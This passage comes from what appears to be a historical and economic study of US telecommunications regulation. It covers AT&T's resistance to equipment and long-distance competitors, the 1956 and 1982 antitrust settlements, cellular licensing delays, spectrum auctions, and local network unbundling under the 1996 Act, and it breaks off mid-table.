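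Some telephone companies resisted even the older rules. In a case that reached the First Circuit (1977), the Puerto Rico Telephone Company had refused to connect privately supplied switchboards. In February 1976, nearly eight years after the Carterfone decision, the FCC had to rule again that a blanket ban was unlawful.

### Harm and competition afterward

The evidence on harm under Part 68 is mostly indirect. Temin writes that experience in the few years after 1968 showed AT&T's protective devices to be unnecessary. But History of Computer Communications describes a 1974 dispute over an answering machine that could have caused harm, the kind of case that testing exists to catch. In 1999 the FCC asked telephone companies, manufacturers and testing laboratories whether the rules were still needed. They replied that the network still needed protection and that few, if any, of the technical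 requirements were unnecessary, but that private bodies could take over most of the work. If registered equipment had been damaging the network, the telephone companies would have had good reason to ask for stricter rules.

The equipment market changed a great deal after the program began. Before it, Hush-A-Phone had sold 125,000 cups in 35 years, fewer than one for every hundred telephones in the country in 1921, and Carter had sold 3,500 Carterfones in eight years. By 2000, the FCC reported, many suppliers offered basic telephones in countless styles at "extremely low prices", along with modems and equipment for people with disabilities. The FCC was praising its own rules, however, and gave no market shares. Cheaper electronics would have brought down prices anyway, and the break-up of AT&T in 1984 also weakened its hold on the market. Showalter and Edelson's *Captured Innovation* gives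 antitrust enforcement much of the credit for the innovation that followed AT&T's monopoly. But without a right to connect, a cheap telephone from another company would have been of little use to Bell's customers.

Part 68 kept the protection that AT&T had asked for and even used AT&T's own limits. The standard jack let the FCC apply those limits where the protective device had guarded the network, at the point where a customer's equipment met the line. But a manufacturer now had to meet published limits instead of satisfying the company whose products it was trying to replace. Published technical standards can therefore serve as a countervailing mechanism, an institution or rule that limits an incumbent's influence. The standards worked partly because the harms were easy to measure. A laboratory can check a telephone's voltage and signal strength in advance, and a telephone that passes will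 behave in much the same way in any house.

The standards still took time to update because every change required a formal rulemaking, and the FCC had to grant waivers for newer technologies such as high-speed internet over telephone lines. In 2001 it handed the publication of technical criteria to a private council sponsored by two industry associations it chose, according to the Federal Register's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001). A 2026 FCC paperwork filing shows that the agency no longer accepts registration applications. Equipment must still be approved elsewhere or connect through protective circuitry.

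## Competition in long-distance calls and the break-up of AT&T, 1959 to 1984

Equipment makers needed only the right to plug into AT&T's network. Companies that wanted to sell long-distance service had to get permission to build lines between cities and then connect both ends to local telephone networks. AT&T, which had long been a regulated monopoly, owned the local companies that served most Americans.

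### Private microwave systems and MCI

By the 1950s telephone companies were sending many long-distance calls by microwave, as narrow radio beams relayed from tower to tower. Some large businesses wanted to build microwave systems for their own calls, and in 1959 the FCC decided that there were enough frequencies to allow it. Its ruling, known as *Above 890* because it covered frequencies above 890 MHz, let businesses build systems for themselves but not sell service to others.

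AT&T responded in 1961 by cutting prices for the customers most likely to leave. Its Telpak tariff gave bulk discounts on private lines, which permanently connect two places without using the switches that route ordinary calls. By the early 1970s, a Telpak customer could rent up to 60 circuits between two points for $30 per mile a month, or up to 240 for $85, according to the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983). Makers of microwave equipment complained that the rates were so low that customers would not build their own systems, while large customers, including the federal government, thought they were too high. The FCC rejected all the challenges to Telpak in 1977, 16 years after the tariff began.

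In 1963 a small company, Microwave Communications, Inc., later MCI, asked the FCC for permission to sell private lines between Chicago and St. Louis. AT&T and other established carriers opposed the application. According to *McGowan at MCI*, the Hagley museum's account of the company under William McGowan, the commissioners split 3 to 3. MCI lobbied aggressively once a seventh commissioner joined, and the FCC approved the application in 1969. That year AT&T proposed a new private-line service, and MCI and the telegraph company Western Union petitioned the FCC to suspend it (FCC, 1969).

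### The specialized carriers

Its approval of MCI prompted what the FCC (1970) called "a large number of applications" from companies that wanted to do the same, including one that planned a network for computer data. In June 1971 the FCC ruled that anyone qualified could compete in "specialized" long-distance services. It did not define these services. It also put off deciding how AT&T had to connect the newcomers, because AT&T had dropped its earlier opposition and agreed to negotiate.

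The two companies then disagreed about what the ruling covered. AT&T said it had to connect MCI only for private lines that did not use local switches. MCI also wanted to sell foreign exchange lines, which give a customer in Washington the equivalent of a local telephone in New York, and a service that linked a large company's offices through local switches. Both services needed connections to AT&T's switched network. MCI complained that AT&T charged it more than Western Union for local lines, and that Bell employees delayed or botched its installations. AT&T denied the mistreatment and said Western Union's old contract no longer covered AT&T's costs.

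By June 1972 MCI had raised $110 million for a planned national network. Talks with AT&T over connections began in September and made little progress in nine months. In August 1973 AT&T decided, without telling MCI, to file its connection terms with 49 state commissions instead of the FCC. An AT&T official said the dispute "would spread to 49 jurisdictions", which would have made it far more expensive for MCI to fight. MCI found out by accident, and AT&T broke off the talks.

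The FCC's chairman declared the state filings unlawful that October, and on December 31 a federal court ordered AT&T to make the connections. An appeals court reversed that order on April 15, 1974. The next day AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice, although the FCC was about to rule and had warned that disconnecting them would break the law. On April 23 the FCC ordered AT&T to provide the connections, and AT&T complied within ten days.

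AT&T also competed on price. In February 1973, a month after MCI announced its national prices, AT&T announced a tariff called Hi-Lo, which lowered private-line rates on busy routes, including many that MCI planned to serve, and raised them on quiet ones. Telpak was already hard for MCI to match. MCI expected to earn an average of $1 per circuit per mile each month, and at that average a customer who needed more than 30 circuits on a route would pay less under Telpak's $30 rate.

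MCI put off building 15 of its 34 planned routes and dismissed almost a third of its employees. It blamed AT&T's refusals and the early announcement of Hi-Lo. AT&T argued that MCI's private lines cost far more to provide than AT&T charged under Telpak, so the business could not have been profitable in any case.

### Execunet

In the fall of 1974 MCI filed a tariff for Execunet, which it described as a private-line service, but customers could use it to dial ordinary long-distance calls to any city that MCI's network reached. The FCC did not notice at first. Hagley recounts that AT&T complained four months after sales began in Texas, and the FCC ordered MCI to stop. While MCI appealed, it could keep its existing customers but not add new ones.

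AT&T had a serious argument against Execunet. The company averaged its long-distance rates across the country, so busy routes helped pay for quiet ones. If rivals took calls on the busy routes, AT&T said, it would have to charge more in thinly populated areas. The FCC's staff had considered a version of this argument before the 1971 ruling, and the court reviewing the case read their report as highly skeptical of it.

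In July 1977 the D.C. Circuit set aside the FCC's order in *MCI Telecommunications Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The court held that the FCC could limit what MCI sold over its network only by explicitly deciding that the public interest required a limit, which it had not done in 1971. The court did not rule that competition in ordinary long-distance calls was desirable.

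The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 16, 1978. Hours later AT&T announced that it would provide no more connections for Execunet, and in February the FCC agreed that AT&T had no obligation to do so. The D.C. Circuit's *MCI Telecommunications Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1978) calls this turn of events "strikingly unfair". AT&T had argued throughout the earlier case that an MCI victory would lead to vigorous competition, which could happen only if AT&T had to connect its rival. In April the court ordered the connections. Execunet became MCI's first real success, and ordinary long-distance service opened to competition over the objections of AT&T and the FCC.

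### The Bell Bill

Meanwhile, AT&T asked Congress to reverse what the FCC had done. Its chairman since 1972, John deButts, had publicly rejected competition in a 1973 speech to state regulators. According to History of Computer Communications' *Antitrust, Computer Inquiry II and the Break-up of AT&T*, he said the push for legislation might be the company's most important public campaign ever. Senator Vance Hartke introduced the Consumer Communications Reform Act, known as the Bell Bill, in 1976. Reason's *Playing Monopoly…For Real*, published that year, counted 16 sponsors in the Senate and 175 in the House.

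Williams (1977), in *Consumer Communications Reform (H.R.8, S.30)*, a Heritage Foundation bulletin, describes its main terms:

- It declared that duplicating telephone facilities and services was "contrary to the public interest".
- The FCC could not license a specialized carrier unless its service was "not like or similar to" anything that a telephone or telegraph company provided.
- AT&T could buy the competitors that the bill drove out of business.
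- The states, rather than the FCC, would regulate customers' telephone equipment, so a small manufacturer might have to satisfy 50 commissions.

Supporters of the bill said that one company could be held responsible for the whole network, keep its parts compatible and run it at the lowest cost. They also argued that competition would help businesses at the expense of ordinary customers. Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired New York's utility commission, called the bill "an abomination" and said its supporters had not shown that the harms they predicted were real. Competitors had taken very little of AT&T's business. In 1975 the new carriers took in $51 million and independent equipment suppliers $143 million, together about half of one percent of the industry's $35 billion in revenue.

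AT&T spent more than $2.5 million lobbying for the bill in 1976, while a committee of five rival carriers had an annual budget of $270,000. History of Computer Communications attributes the bill's failure to its heavy-handed terms, which left no room for compromise, and to the way its backers introduced it, which alienated Lionel Van Deerlin, the chairman of the House communications subcommittee. Van Deerlin instead called hearings on competition in general, and the bill stalled. Hartke, its Senate sponsor, left Congress at the end of 1976. Supporters reintroduced the bill in January 1977, but Williams names only eight House sponsors and reports that the subcommittee gave it low priority. The bill was AT&T's clearest attempt at entry-barrier capture after 1934, since it would have excluded rivals from services named in the statute. Its failure shows that money and many sponsors could not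 make up for an unfriendly subcommittee chairman.

### The 1956 consent decree

AT&T had done better with an earlier administration. In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolizing telephone equipment. It wanted to separate the two and split Western Electric into three competitors. Judge Harold Greene of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted what happened next in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.* (1983). In June 1953 Attorney General Herbert Brownell met AT&T's general counsel at a resort in West Virginia. By the counsel's account, Brownell said that someone should find a way "to get rid of the case", and that AT&T could easily name practices to give up without real injury to its business. The secretary of defense then sent Brownell a letter, written by AT&T, warning that separating Western Electric would harm national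 security.

The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court turns into a binding order. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its patents to any applicant and stay out of every business except regulated communications. A House subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit". Stanley Barnes, who had led the Justice Department's antitrust division, replied that confining AT&T to a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices and the exclusion of other suppliers. AT&T's national defense argument was self-serving but had some substance, because its research arm, Bell Labs, had done vital work on radar and ran a nuclear weapons laboratory. Even so, the documents show that the company acted with intent and that the government dropped the remedies it had sought. Few cases come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for corrosive capture,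 in which a firm gets the law weakened.

The decree did have one large benefit, though not for telephone customers. It made 7,820 patents free to use, about 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. Before that, Bell had charged licensees between 1 and 6 percent of their sales. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measures how much inventors used the patents by counting how often later patents cited them. It compares Bell's patents with others that came out in the same year, covered the same technology and had received the same number of citations before 1949. The matched patents show roughly how many citations Bell's would have received without the decree.

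In the working-paper version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others. Other companies cited the two groups equally often until 1954. Citations to Bell's patents pulled ahead the year after AT&T offered to license them, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years, the decree raised citations by 17 percent, or about 1,000. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. They cited Bell's patents 32 percent more often, while large, old companies cited them about 6 percent more often. Citations are an imperfect measure, because patent examiners add some of them. But companies that gained nothing from the free licenses did not start citing Bell's patents more, which supports the view that the decree caused the increase.

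About 42 percent of the patents covered telecommunications, and the study found no increase in that field. An inventor could use Bell's telephone patents for free but had almost nobody to sell a telephone to, because Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other telephones. In other industries, AT&T did not control the customers, and the decree barred it from competing. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, credited the antitrust suit with letting the independent semiconductor industry get started.

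### The 1974 suit

In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, which gave staff who resented the 1956 settlement another chance. This time the department sought to separate AT&T from its local companies as well as from Western Electric. It argued that AT&T used its control of local telephone service to exclude competitors from long-distance service and equipment.

AT&T's strategy was to challenge the suit's legality, delay it, and seek help from Congress. Its lawyers argued that the 1956 decree had settled the matter and that only the FCC had authority over the company. The FCC told the court that it saw no general reason why antitrust law should not apply, and the judge agreed. These and other disputes stopped the exchange of evidence for more than thirty months. Greene took over the case in 1978, made both sides narrow their claims on a fixed schedule, and opened the trial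 in January 1981. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* reports that boxes of evidence filled the courthouse hallway.

By then AT&T faced about sixty private antitrust suits. In June 1980 a jury awarded MCI $600 million, which the law automatically tripled to $1.8 billion. In 1983 the Seventh Circuit upheld some of the jury's findings, rejected others, and ordered a new trial on damages. It held that a monopolist must share a facility that a rival needs and cannot reasonably duplicate, as long as sharing is feasible, and that AT&T's local network was such a facility. But it threw out the finding that the Hi-Lo rates were predatory.

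Charles Brown, who succeeded deButts in 1979, told employees and customers that AT&T was now a competitor. In 1981 William Baxter, a Stanford law professor, became head of the antitrust division. He wanted AT&T to give up the part of its business that was still a monopoly and keep the rest. AT&T worried that Congress might pass something worse, and the two sides announced a settlement on January 8, 1982.

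They also claimed that a law requiring judges to review antitrust settlements did not apply to theirs. Greene wrote that this reasoning could "most charitably be described as disingenuous". He considered more than 600 public comments, insisted on ten changes, and approved the settlement that August.

### Separation and equal access

Structural separation means splitting a company so that the owner of a monopoly no longer competes with the firms that depend on it. On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its 22 local operating companies, which became seven regional companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Restructuring the U.S. Domestic Telephone Industry* (1984). AT&T kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Labs. It was also freed from the 1956 decree and could enter the computer business.

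The settlement, set out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), gave the new local companies two main duties.

1. They had to give every long-distance carrier connections "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. Until then, MCI's customers had usually dialed a local number and a personal code before the number they wanted. Under equal access, customers could choose a carrier in advance and dial as AT&T's customers did. If a local company could not yet offer an equal connection, it had to pass on any savings from providing a worse one.
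2. They could not sell long-distance service or manufacture equipment, so they would have no rivals of their own to discriminate against. A court could lift these limits if a company showed there was no substantial possibility that it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the new market.

When the local companies billed customers for AT&T, the bills had to include a notice that customers could choose another company for long-distance calls, and many did. AT&T had controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities in 1956, according to Watzinger and colleagues. Its share of long-distance revenue, a different measure, fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to about 65 percent in 1990 and roughly half by 1995.

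### Objections to the break-up

Critics said from the start that the government was risking the world's best telephone system for unclear gains. When the Justice Department filed the suit, the *Wall Street Journal* asked what problem could justify the risk, and a department spokesman admitted that he could not promise lower rates. Many members of Congress worried that local rates would rise, because profits from long-distance calls helped keep them low. Higher local rates did hurt some households, but competition was the main cause. Rivals that took AT&T's long-distance customers would have reduced the subsidy even if AT&T had stayed whole.

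Others think the break-up was unnecessary because MCI had already won its connections in 1978, and new technology would have opened the rest of the market. MCI's growth before 1984 supports this view. But getting those connections had taken a letter from the FCC's chairman, an injunction, an FCC order and two appeals court rulings, and after several of these AT&T had found a new reason to refuse. The break-up removed AT&T's incentive to make its rivals' connections worse. Regulators could perhaps have ordered equal access while AT&T still owned the local companies, but they would have had to police a company that still had that incentive.

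In hindsight, the strongest criticism of the settlement is that it split AT&T in the wrong place. It treated local service as a natural monopoly and long-distance service as the competitive business of the future, and AT&T evidently agreed, since it kept long-distance. AT&T sold computers, bought the computer maker NCR, and then in 1995 voluntarily decided to spin off its equipment business and most of Bell Labs. The local companies kept their monopolies until Congress tried to open local service to competition with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which also gave those companies a way back into long-distance service. In 2005 one of the seven local companies, SBC, bought AT&T and took its name. Verizon, which had grown out of two others, bought MCI soon afterward.

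## Mobile telephone licenses and the alternatives to them, 1968 to 2003

While AT&T was trying to keep MCI out of long-distance service, it was also waiting for the FCC to let it offer cellular telephone service. AT&T had offered mobile telephones since 1946, but a single powerful transmitter served everyone within about 50 miles, so each call occupied a channel across a whole city. Customers in New York could wait years for service. Bell Labs proposed dividing a city into small cells, each with its own low-power transmitter. Cells a few miles apart could use the same channel for different calls, and a switch would pass each call to the next cell as the caller drove. According to Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, this promised to make room for a thousand times as many users.

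### Fourteen years of rulemaking

In 1968 the FCC proposed giving mobile radio the frequencies of television channels 70 to 83, which few stations used. Broadcasters objected, but in 1970 the FCC set aside 64 MHz for cellular service, which started an argument among the mobile radio companies. Taxi firms and other private radio users wanted more of the band for themselves. So did Motorola, which dominated the sale of private systems and spent years disputing AT&T's technical designs. Small radio companies, which the FCC had licensed since the 1940s to compete with the telephone companies' mobile service, feared that cellular would ruin them.

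In 1974 the FCC decided that each area would have one cellular system, run by the telephone company. In 1975 it opened that single license to any qualified carrier. The radio companies sued, arguing that AT&T would win anyway because it had all the technology. An appeals court upheld the plan in 1976 but warned that competing applications would cause long hearings in virtually every large city. Meanwhile AT&T had asked to run a trial in Chicago, which Motorola and the radio companies opposed. The FCC took 20 months to approve the trial, and it started in January 1979. That year AT&T told a House subcommittee that it would accept two systems in each area, one for the telephone company and one for a competitor. The FCC adopted a similar plan in 1981 and settled the details in March 1982. Commercial service began in Chicago in October 1983, after it had begun in Japan and the Nordic countries.

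Here the dominant telephone company sought a new service, and other established firms caused much of the delay. Davis relied on AT&T participants for this account, but others also blame Motorola. An article published by FEE, a free-market foundation, argues that Motorola worked to hold cellular back because its best customers would have faced new competition. The article also faults AT&T for not pushing harder because it expected little money from mobile service. AT&T had also held out for a single system until 1979. Around the time of the break-up, it predicted about 1 million cellular subscribers by 1999, but there were 42 million by the end of 1996.

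### A license reserved for the telephone company

The FCC divided 40 MHz equally between two licenses in each area and reserved one of them for the local telephone company. *Statement of Commissioner Joseph R. Fogarty* (Fogarty, 1981) explains that the FCC made this reservation because telephone companies had the expertise and capital to build quickly and could make their systems compatible across the country. The reservation was to last five years.

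The second license was partly meant to keep telephone companies from delaying cellular service. In its *Comments on Cellular Radio* (1981), written for Congress, the FCC acknowledged that a telephone company with the only license might want to delay a service that could someday replace its wires. Delay would be pointless if a competitor could offer the service. Telephone companies also had to connect competing cellular systems on terms as good as those they gave their own, and to let other firms resell their service.

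AT&T's case for a single system rested on cost. It estimated that cutting each system from 64 MHz to 20 would raise the investment per customer from about $650 to $1,600, not counting the telephone in the car. The concern was partly justified, since systems in New York and Los Angeles ran short of capacity in the late 1980s. But two systems with 20 MHz each, and later 25, were enough to build a large industry, although the FCC had once been told that a single provider needed 75 MHz. The cost argument was a better reason to give cellular more spectrum than to grant a monopoly.

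The reservation gave the telephone companies a head start. They settled most of their overlapping claims by forming partnerships while their competitors were still fighting over the other license, and they typically opened a year or two earlier. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, finds that the head start did no lasting harm. The competitors could resell the telephone company's service until their own networks were ready, and in many cities they had more customers than the telephone company by 1996. Davis adds that the competitors complained continually about the connections they got from local telephone companies. In 1985 Pactel, a telephone company, bought the San Francisco license meant for the telephone companies' competitors, and many similar purchases followed.

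Competition between the two companies in each area was also weak. *Concerns About Competition in the Cellular Telephone Service Industry* (1992), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, recommended that the FCC study the market further and consider more licensing.

### The cost of the delay

Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley estimated in 1991 that the FCC's delay, which they assumed was ten years, had cost the country about $85 billion. As quoted in Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, they reasoned that the FCC could have issued licenses in 1972, right after its 1970 decision, and that systems could have been running in 1973. That schedule is optimistic, because AT&T filed its technical description only in December 1971, and in 1979 it still wanted up to two years between a construction permit and the first service.

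Hausman instead estimated how much customers gained from being able to buy cellular service. A customer willing to pay $100 a month for a service priced at $60 gains $40 a month by buying it, and loses that $40 each month the service is unavailable. Hausman compared prices and subscriber numbers in the 30 largest metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993 and found that a price 10 percent higher went with about 5 percent fewer subscribers. From this Hausman calculated that cellular service was worth between $24 billion and $50 billion a year to its customers, beyond what they paid.

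Hausman then estimated what customers had lost in 1983, when they should already have had the service for ten years. He put that year's loss at $33.5 billion if prices had been 50 percent higher than in 1994, and at $16.7 billion if demand had also been half as strong. He put the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion.

The calculation depends on guesses about people who would have paid far more than anyone was charged. The economist Ariel Pakes, commenting on the paper, noted that Hausman's main demand curve, taken literally, implies an infinite benefit. Pakes still found the lower estimate believable, because it requires only that the most eager business customer would pay about $100 a month, and some cities already charged more than that.

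Gregory Rosston, an FCC economist, raised two stronger objections. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so an earlier service would have been much more expensive than Hausman assumed. And the FCC's plans of 1974 and 1975 allowed only one operator per area, so a faster decision might have produced a monopoly. Both points reduce Hausman's estimate, especially for the early 1970s, when few people could have afforded a mobile telephone. The loss was probably still in the tens of billions of dollars, and neither the FCC nor the companies that prolonged the dispute had to pay it.

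### Hearings and lotteries

The FCC first awarded licenses outside the telephone companies' share through comparative hearings, in which applicants argued before a judge about who would serve the public best. Regulators had chosen among broadcasters in much the same way since the 1920s. Hearings favored applicants who could afford good lawyers and engineers. By some estimates in RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses*, each hearing cost an applicant several hundred thousand dollars, and a participant recalled that some markets were decided by a difference of one cell site. Appeals held up a few markets well into the 1990s. The delay could benefit an established company even if it had not applied, because its network had no rival until the hearings ended.

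Applications soon overwhelmed the FCC, which received 194 for the 30 largest markets and 567 for the markets ranked 61 to 90. It turned to lotteries, which Congress had authorized in 1982, to award licenses in the smaller markets. Commissioner Quello called the result "a game of chance, pure and simple."

If a lottery awards a license worth $1 million and an application costs $230, the fee the FCC eventually charged, entering is worthwhile until there are more than about 4,300 applicants. In the early years there was no fee, and businesses known as application mills sold standard forms to anyone. *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*, by Kwerel and Williams of the FCC's staff, reports that the agency received nearly 400,000 cellular applications, so many that shelves broke at its processing center. It also reports that six years passed between the decision to use lotteries and the last drawing.

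Many lottery winners never intended to build a network and sold their licenses. Wealthy established companies could buy these licenses, so the lottery delayed their expansion without preventing it. The payments went to the winners instead of the public. The local telephone company kept its reserved license without having to enter the lottery.

### Auctions

In 1993, Congress authorized auctions, 34 years after Coase proposed selling frequencies. Auctions give the license to the highest bidder, and applicants spend less on lawyers and lobbyists. Gregson's *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* describes an FCC report that gave the average time from application to license as 720 days for hearings, 412 for lotteries and 233 for auctions. The FCC was promoting its own program, and these figures leave out the years it took to decide which frequencies to offer. But the gap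 is large, and by early 2001 auctions had also raised more than $32 billion.

Kwerel and Strack (2001) argue in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* that a company cannot raise its prices to recover what it paid for a license, just as a landlord who paid too much for a building cannot charge more rent than the one next door. Many people expected companies to pass the price on to customers, but cellular prices support Kwerel and Strack. FCC charts show that in New York and Los Angeles, where one of the two licenses was sold in 1990, the buyer charged no more over the next few years than the competitor that had received its license for free.

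Kwerel and Strack also argue that the company willing to pay the most is generally the one that can best serve customers. This may not be true when one of the bidders is an incumbent. Suppose one company provides mobile service in a city, and the government auctions a second license. The table shows each company's profit over the life of the license, before subtracting the license's price.

| Winner of the auction | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
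|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $100 million | 0 |
| Entrant | $60 million | $25 million |

The entrant will bid up to $25 million. The incumbent will bid up to $40 million, even if it would never use the frequencies, because it would lose that much if the entrant won. The incumbent therefore wins, and customers never get the lower prices that would have cut its profit, an outcome economists call foreclosure.

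Outbidding an entrant to keep it out is harder for an incumbent to justify when other incumbents would share the benefit or when it would have to buy several licenses. If entry would cost two incumbents $20 million each, neither would outbid the entrant alone, and each would prefer the other to pay. If the government sold three suitable licenses at once, a single incumbent would have to buy all three, for about $75 million, to save $40 million.

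In 1994 the FCC also capped the mobile spectrum one company could hold in an area at 45 MHz. It was preparing to auction 120 MHz for a new generation of mobile service, known as personal communications services, in blocks of 30 and 10 MHz. A cellular company that already held 25 MHz could not add a 30 MHz block in its own area. Cellular and the new service together had 170 MHz, so using all of it required at least four companies. In the example, a cap would let the entrant win, probably for less than the incumbent would have paid, so the Treasury would give up some revenue in return for competition. Critics said a cap could also stop successful companies from getting the capacity they needed. *A General Framework for Competitive Analysis in Wireless Telecommunications* argues that such policies artificially constrained the market.

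Bidding credits gave small companies a discount. With a 25 percent credit, the entrant in the example could bid about $33 million and pay $25 million, still not enough to beat a $40 million bid. Credits help a small firm against a somewhat richer one but do little against foreclosure, and an established carrier could finance a small partner to collect the discount. The FCC also let small companies pay in installments, and some bid more than they could afford. One of them, NextWave, went bankrupt, and the Supreme Court ruled in January 2003 that the FCC could not cancel its licenses for nonpayment. By then, much of that spectrum had been idle for years.

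The cap ended the same month. The FCC had decided in 2001 to review purchases and mergers one at a time instead. In 2004 Cingular, which belonged to two of the former Bell companies, bought AT&T Wireless and became the country's largest mobile carrier.

### Devices that need no license

In May 1985 the FCC let anyone use low-power radio devices without a license in three bands, around 915, 2,450 and 5,800 MHz. Michael Marcus, an engineer on its staff, had championed the idea. Existing users of the airwaves objected that the devices would cause interference. The FCC confined the devices to bands where microwave ovens and industrial machines already made radio noise, and limited their power to one watt. It also required them to spread their signals across a wide range of frequencies, which made them less likely to disturb other equipment.

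Manufacturers had to show that each model met the standard, much as telephone makers did under Part 68, and users could then operate it without a license. The devices could not cause harmful interference to licensed services and had to tolerate any interference they received. Nobody owned these bands, so no firm could buy them to keep competitors out.

NCR wanted to connect its cash registers without wires. In the late 1980s it began working toward a common standard through the engineers' association IEEE, which published it as 802.11 in 1997. A faster version followed in 1999, when manufacturers adopted the name Wi-Fi and Apple started offering it in laptops. That was 14 years after the FCC's decision, about as long as cellular service had taken, but companies had been free to sell wireless products throughout.

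Hazlett, writing in The American Interest, objects that regulators still decide how much spectrum to leave open, without knowing how else it would be used. He would make the companies that want open bands bid for them. The economist Paul Milgrom and two colleagues compare this to asking visitors to a public park to bid against property developers, because the benefits are spread among too many people for them to organize. Hazlett replies that cities buy the land for parks at market prices, so at least they know what it costs.

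Open bands also have incumbents. When mobile carriers proposed using the Wi-Fi frequencies for a technology called LTE-U, the Wi-Fi Alliance, which represents cable and technology companies, objected that it would crowd out existing users. A trade journal reported that tests had shown LTE-U to be either harmless or ruinous to Wi-Fi, "depending on which party is to be believed".

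## Opening local telephone networks under the Telecommunications Act of 1996

In the mid-1990s, nearly every American home and office still depended on one local company's wire for telephone service. The 1984 break-up of AT&T had separated the local telephone companies from it but had not given them competitors. Most states had granted each company an exclusive territory, and even without that protection, a newcomer would have had to run a wire to every building it wanted to serve.

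President Bill Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act on February 8, 1996. The Act ended the exclusive territories and required the incumbents to help their competitors. Senator John Breaux, a leading supporter, said companies would have to let rivals come in and "try to beat your economic brains out".

### The bargain

Section 251, which the Act added to communications law, gave a new company three ways to enter a local market:

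- It could build its own network and connect it to the incumbent's.
- It could lease parts of the incumbent's network, such as the wire to a customer's house, and supply the rest itself. The duty to rent out parts separately is called unbundling.
- It could buy the incumbent's service at a wholesale price and resell it under its own name.

Under the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, AT&T had connected independents only for calls of more than fifty miles, at an extra charge and in one direction. Section 251 of the 1996 Act required incumbents to connect competitors at any technically feasible point, with a connection at least as good as their own. Incumbents also had to make room in their buildings for competitors' equipment. Every local company, old or new, had to let departing customers keep their numbers where feasible and pay other local companies for completing its calls. Small rural companies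 were exempt from the incumbents' duties until a state commission decided otherwise.

Section 252 set out how the companies would settle their terms.

1. The newcomer sent a request, and both sides had to negotiate in good faith. They could agree on almost anything, as long as it did not discriminate against other companies or harm the public interest.
2. Either side could ask the state commission to mediate at any point.
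3. Between the 135th and 160th day after the request, either side could ask the commission to arbitrate whatever remained in dispute. The commission had to follow the FCC's rules and finish within nine months of the request.

The Act sent newcomers to the state commissions, as AT&T had tried to do with MCI in 1973, but it imposed deadlines and a single set of federal rules.

In return, the Bell companies could enter the long-distance business, which the 1982 settlement had closed to them. They could immediately sell long-distance service outside their own territories, but they needed the FCC's approval for each state to sell it to customers inside them. Section 271 listed 14 conditions for approval, including unbundled lines and switches, fair access to telephone poles, and directory listings for competitors' customers. The FCC had 90 days to decide and had to give "substantial weight" to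 the Justice Department's opinion.

The FCC rejected the Bell companies' first five applications to offer long-distance service. Bell Atlantic, which later became Verizon, won approval for New York in December 1999, and by the end of 2003 the Bell companies had approval in every state they served. The prospect of long-distance revenue gave them a reason to cooperate that AT&T had lacked in dealing with MCI. That reason disappeared once the FCC granted approval, and the agency could then only threaten to fine a company or suspend its approval.

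### What a leased line should cost

The right to lease an incumbent's lines is of little use if the incumbent can set any price it likes. The Act required prices to reflect cost but barred the traditional method of setting them, in which regulators added up what a company had spent and allowed a profit on top. Incumbents had always known more about their costs than regulators did, and could exaggerate them.

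The FCC chose a pricing formula called total element long-run incremental cost, or TELRIC. It bases the price of each part of the network on what that part would cost to provide today with the most efficient technology available, assuming the incumbent's exchange buildings stay where they are. The price also includes a share of the company's general costs.

The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated the formula in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* (2002) with a line that would cost $100 to build. The first column of the table gives the Court's figures for one year, and the other two each change one assumption.

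| | Efficient new line ($100, lasts 11 years) | Incumbent's actual line ($150, lasts 11 years) | Efficient new line that lasts only 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Interest at 10% | $10 | $15 | $10 |
| Depreciation | $9 | $14 | $20 |
| Yearly price | $20 | $30 | $31 |

An incumbent that had spent $150 would complain that the $20 price made it lose money on every line it leased out. But the price depends as much on how long the line will last as on whose costs the regulator uses. The FCC left the lifetime and the interest rate to the state commissions, which could assume a shorter lifetime or a higher interest rate if the incumbent proved it was justified. In practice, each side usually presented its own economic model, and the commission took some figures from each. New York's commission based its price for lines on fiber-optic cable, although competitors argued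 that copper was cheaper for voice calls.

The incumbents told the Court that the formula would confiscate their property. They compared the $342 billion in equipment on their books with an estimate of $180 billion for building a new network. The Court pointed out that $342 billion was the value before depreciation. After depreciation, the equipment was worth $166 billion, less than the estimate for the new network.

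### Nine years in court

Incumbents and state commissions began suing soon after the FCC issued its rules in August 1996. An appeals court ruled that the states, not the FCC, had the power to choose the pricing method. In *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court restored that power to the FCC but threw out the agency's list of the parts that incumbents had to lease. Verizon, an incumbent, described the decision in its press release *Supreme Court strikes down blanket unbundling rules* as an opening to challenge the price formula, TELRIC, too. The Court upheld the formula in 2002.

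The list of parts caused more trouble. Congress had told the FCC to consider whether lacking a particular part would "impair" a competitor's ability to offer service. The FCC tried three times to define that standard.

| FCC rules | When an incumbent had to lease a part | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
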